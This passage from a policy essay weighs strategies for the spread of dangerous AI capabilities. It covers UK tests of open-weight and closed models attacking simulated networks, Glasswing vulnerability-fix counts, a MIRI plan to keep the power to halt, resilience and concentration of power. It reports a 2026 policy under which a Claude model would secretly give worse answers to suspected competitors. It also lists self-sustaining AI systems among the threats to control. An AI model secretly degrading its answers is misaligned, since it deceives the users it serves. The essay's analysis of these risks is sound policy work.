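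An open-weight model reached the level of Mythos in the autumn, although the best closed models had moved further ahead by then. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated company networks, which no open-weight model had done before. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference could easily be chance. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did, and both failed on the hardest network.

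Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success. But as in the institute's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders.

Defenders therefore had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of an open-weight model with similar hacking ability, or five months counting from the release of Mythos 5. That is much less than the 11 months scaling01 projected from general benchmarks. The next period has already begun, since two newer OpenAI models have completed the hardest network. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

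Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software shows how much of this work defenders finished. The security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) give these totals:

| Date | Findings | Marked fixed | Withdrawn | Duplicates |
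|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | 26,153 | 202 | 245 | 2 |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 | 419 | 1,654 |

In two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The share of findings marked fixed by November, 0.6 percent, is misleadingly low because most of the findings were unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October.

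A fairer measure counts only flaws that the software's maintainers have heard about. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of 4,866 flaws that maintainers knew about but had not yet fixed. They had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they knew about. Fixing the rest would take 13 years at 31 fixes a month, the average over the seven months. Finishing within another seven months would take about 700 fixes a month.

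The true number of fixes is certainly higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also went more than three months without updating the ledger. But many of the flaws may not matter much, since VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

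Even so, there were clearly too few people to check and repair flaws, and the head start did little to change that. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this passes the checking on to maintainers, and notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A government that wants to use the next critical period well should therefore pay for reviewers and maintainers before that period starts. It should also try not to exclude defenders. In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, including those who protect software.

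### Preserving the power to halt

Repairing flaws quickly doesn't help if a future model is too dangerous for anyone to have. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided the risk was unacceptable, and what they must do now to keep that option.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, greatly help in building one that could, or be modified to do either. An AI system that automates AI research could therefore qualify even if it seemed harmless itself.

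His plan is based on an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2025. It has five main parts:

- Countries ban training runs above a compute limit.
- They move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and send new chips only to those sites.
- Inspectors and monitoring devices check that nobody uses the chips for prohibited training.
- Countries restrict research that would make the limit ineffective.
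- Each country lets the others verify that it is complying.

People could keep using existing models, which would make a halt less costly.

**Limits on research** are necessary because a compute limit works only if models trained below it are safe. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models under the limit, and eventually on clusters too small to monitor. The table uses the duration formula to show how this affects the time until a group with $1 million can match the example run. It starts from chips that improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms that improve threefold.

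| What the agreement achieves | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 |
| Stops chips from getting cheaper | 4.6 |
| Halves the speed of algorithmic progress | 5.4 |
| Stops algorithmic progress | 12.8 |

Stopping all chip improvements gains less time than slowing research by half. A ban on large training runs might itself slow research somewhat if the most important methods depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. But Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

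He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments might not let inspectors into classified laboratories. If AI systems learned to do the research, watching human researchers would achieve little.

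The plan puts **prevention before containment** because training a model takes far more chips than running one. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters. They could also never be sure that its developer had deleted every copy, since ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, and a developer could secretly keep a copy more easily than an outsider could steal one.

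Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option to halt, and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Losing track of existing chips | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| New training methods and greater use of inference | Losing track of chip production | AI companies' political influence |
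| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small clusters | Refusal to allow international verification |
| Release of such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of AI systems that can survive without human help | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Geopolitical changes, such as war between the United States and China | |

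Nobody knows exactly when any of these losses would become permanent, so he advises governments to act early. He recommends that they track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring devices, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct chip purchases and encouraging them to rent computing power through the cloud.

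A halt would demand much more of countries than these fairly modest steps. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off and let rivals inspect them, which would also stop people from using existing models. They might even have to threaten force against a country that broke the agreement. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that distrustful rivals can accept intrusive inspections.

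Pilz and colleagues mention a smaller version, in which leading developers agree among themselves to pause when they find a capability too dangerous. This would be much quicker to arrange, but could work only while few developers had that capability.

Critics worry most about the powers a halt would give governments. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a government trying to stop a capability from spreading would have to keep extending its control. It might begin by controlling chips, then require approval for each model release, and later restrict what researchers can publish or where they can work. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Limits on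 AI research would meet at least the first two criteria, so they would need a very strong justification.

Barnett answers that his immediate proposals do not halt anything, and that governments would need many of the same mechanisms just to slow or steer AI development. This is a good defence of chip tracking, but none of his immediate proposals would slow algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then after three years a treaty would need a compute limit 27 times lower to prevent equally capable models. The politically easier version of his strategy therefore preserves an option that becomes less effective every year, while a version that included research limits from the start would create most of the political problems its critics fear.

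### Accepting diffusion and investing in resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan assume that the barrier has almost gone. They estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, which is roughly what happened with Mythos. They argue that if restrictions gain so little time, governments should concentrate on defences that work wherever an attack comes from. They don't oppose every restriction, and regard export controls and testing before release as fairly modest ones.

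Toner favours many of the same defences, but her strategy depends more on warning. An adaptation buffer is useful only if someone forecasts the capability, whereas a hospital that can restore its records from a backup is safer even from an attack nobody foresaw.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism on the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers took down major shopping sites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, releasing fixes faster, and paying people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Another example is fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Anyone can download them, and they find flaws on a scale no human can match. They have still helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access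 to their own systems.

Open-weight models could help defenders in the same way. A school or a small town could use K3.1 Pro to test its own network for a few hundred dollars, without asking an American company for access, though it would then need someone to fix any weaknesses it found.

Governments would have to pay for such help, since schools, hospitals and power grids often lack security staff. Kapoor and Narayanan also want rewards for people who find flaws in software outside the technology industry. In biology, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to get past these controls.

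Public budgets and thousands of organisations pay for resilience, while the cost of restricting models falls mainly on a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they consider the American federal government poor at providing all three. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily.

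Kapoor and Narayanan's history is also an imperfect guide to the future. Computer security improved through decades of attacks that society survived, but society can't learn in the same way from an engineered pandemic. They reply that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can control some of these now. That is a good reply as long as AI does not also make the practical work much easier.

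Pilz and colleagues point out that even if the leading developers recognised that nobody could control an AI system and refused to deploy it, falling costs would eventually let others build one like it. Resilience might limit the damage, but the history of fuzzers and worms offers little evidence that it would.

### Treating concentration as the danger

Giving the best models only to selected companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos, helps those companies defend themselves but also gives them power over everyone else. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that this power could be a greater danger than misuse. He opposes proposals to license the development of advanced models. He argues that ordinary liability law is enough if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and that licensing would put AI in the hands of a few companies and officials if it becomes the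 most powerful technology in history.

Howard's main premise is that full access to a model is worth much more than access through a restricted service. People with the weights can train the model further, study how it works, remove its safeguards and use it to build better models. The more valuable full access becomes, the harder others will try to steal the weights, bribe employees or take over the institutions that control them.

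He would regulate how people use AI but not how they develop it. Businesses would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and the riskiest uses would need safety checks. Governments would protect dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, instead of policing all computers.

An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, adds that dependence on a few models creates risks of its own. One security flaw could affect thousands of applications at once, and every employer using the same model could mistakenly reject the same job applicants. A few companies would also gain great influence over what people can say to AI systems and what they hear from them.

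Howard's argument that compute limits can't be enforced is weaker. He expected people around the world to train large models together over the internet, but such runs are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. His worry about concentration doesn't depend on that prediction. It becomes more serious if those companies stay ahead, because cheap access to last year's capabilities gives little protection against a company with much better ones.

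Openness also has a serious drawback, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publication. Howard answers that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that many independent experts would find threats sooner than a few companies could. This argument is persuasive for software flaws that a defender can repair, but much less so for a pathogen that spreads before anyone has a treatment.

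Konwinski takes a more moderate position in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the risk. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, strong models and engineering support. Governments, charities and companies would pay for it. Independent researchers could then look for dangers without joining a secretive company.

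A useful commons would be expensive but within a government's means. Training one model with a tenth of Grok 4's compute would cost about $83 million at March 2026 rental prices. If final training runs used 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the commons' research compute, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total compute cost would be about $370 million to $860 million, excluding salaries. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to methods those companies overlook.

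The commons would not have to publish every model. Pilz and colleagues recommend structured access, in which developers share a model's parameters only with responsible researchers. This would meet Konwinski's demand for independent study better than Howard's demand for equal power, because someone would still decide which researchers get access.

### Who checks the few developers

The first two strategies rely on leading developers to find dangers and report them honestly. Those developers also profit from releasing their models and decide whose use counts as dangerous. Konwinski describes a 2026 policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. For Konwinski, the deeper problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

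Government control also brings problems. Lawfare warns that reviewing new models under unknown standards and contested legal authority could reward companies for good relations with officials instead of for safety. A review before public release could also miss models that a company uses only internally. According to Martin, Anthropic said in December 2026 that it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption, following reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Outsiders have little basis for judging that restriction, though it may well be wise.

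The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 can establish whether a company followed its own safety rules, but not whether the rules were good enough. Barnett suggests stronger measures, including protection for employees who report wrongdoing and permanent inspectors modelled on those at American nuclear plants. A legislature could also check the government by writing down the standards for restricting a model, letting companies and users appeal, and allowing inspectors to publish their findings without permission from the company or the agency that sent them. Inspectors should also see internal models, since a developer that misused its advantage would probably use its best model to do so.

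### Choosing a strategy

The choice depends on three estimates, which a government should make separately for each danger.

The duration formula estimates how long the barrier will last if others have to train a comparable model themselves. But open-weight models or theft may spread the capability sooner, so a government should plan for the shortest of these times. For hacking, the shortest time is currently about five to seven months.

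The danger from a capability may be absolute, in which case everyone who reaches it adds to the risk. It may instead be relative to what others can do, in which case the barrier matters less than how large the leaders' advantage becomes.

To assess whether defence can keep pace with attack, a government can compare how long defenders take to find weaknesses, repair them and install the fixes with how long the capability takes to spread. Judging by the Glasswing figures, defenders of open-source software are currently far too slow, but more reviewers and maintainers could change that. Adding staff would not help against a danger that has no known defence.

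These estimates will often be uncertain. Tracking chips, testing models for dangerous capabilities, screening DNA orders and paying people to repair software are useful under several of the strategies, so a government can start on them before it decides on the rest.

| Barrier | Danger | Can defence keep pace? | Main strategy | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year | Absolute | Yes | Invest in resilience | Pay for repairs, backups and security staff |
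| Under a year | Absolute | No | None is adequate | Delay the release of weights, control materials and equipment, and seek an emergency pause |
| One year or more | Absolute | Yes | Build defences in the critical period | Test leading models and give defenders early access |
| One year or more | Absolute | No | Preserve the power to halt | Track chips, negotiate verification and decide early whether to limit research |
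| Any length, with leaders staying ahead | Relative | Yes | Limit concentration | Fund a research commons and give defenders access to leading models |
| Any length, with leaders staying ahead | Relative | No | Limit concentration and keep the power to halt | Inspect leaders' internal models and negotiate limits between rival countries |
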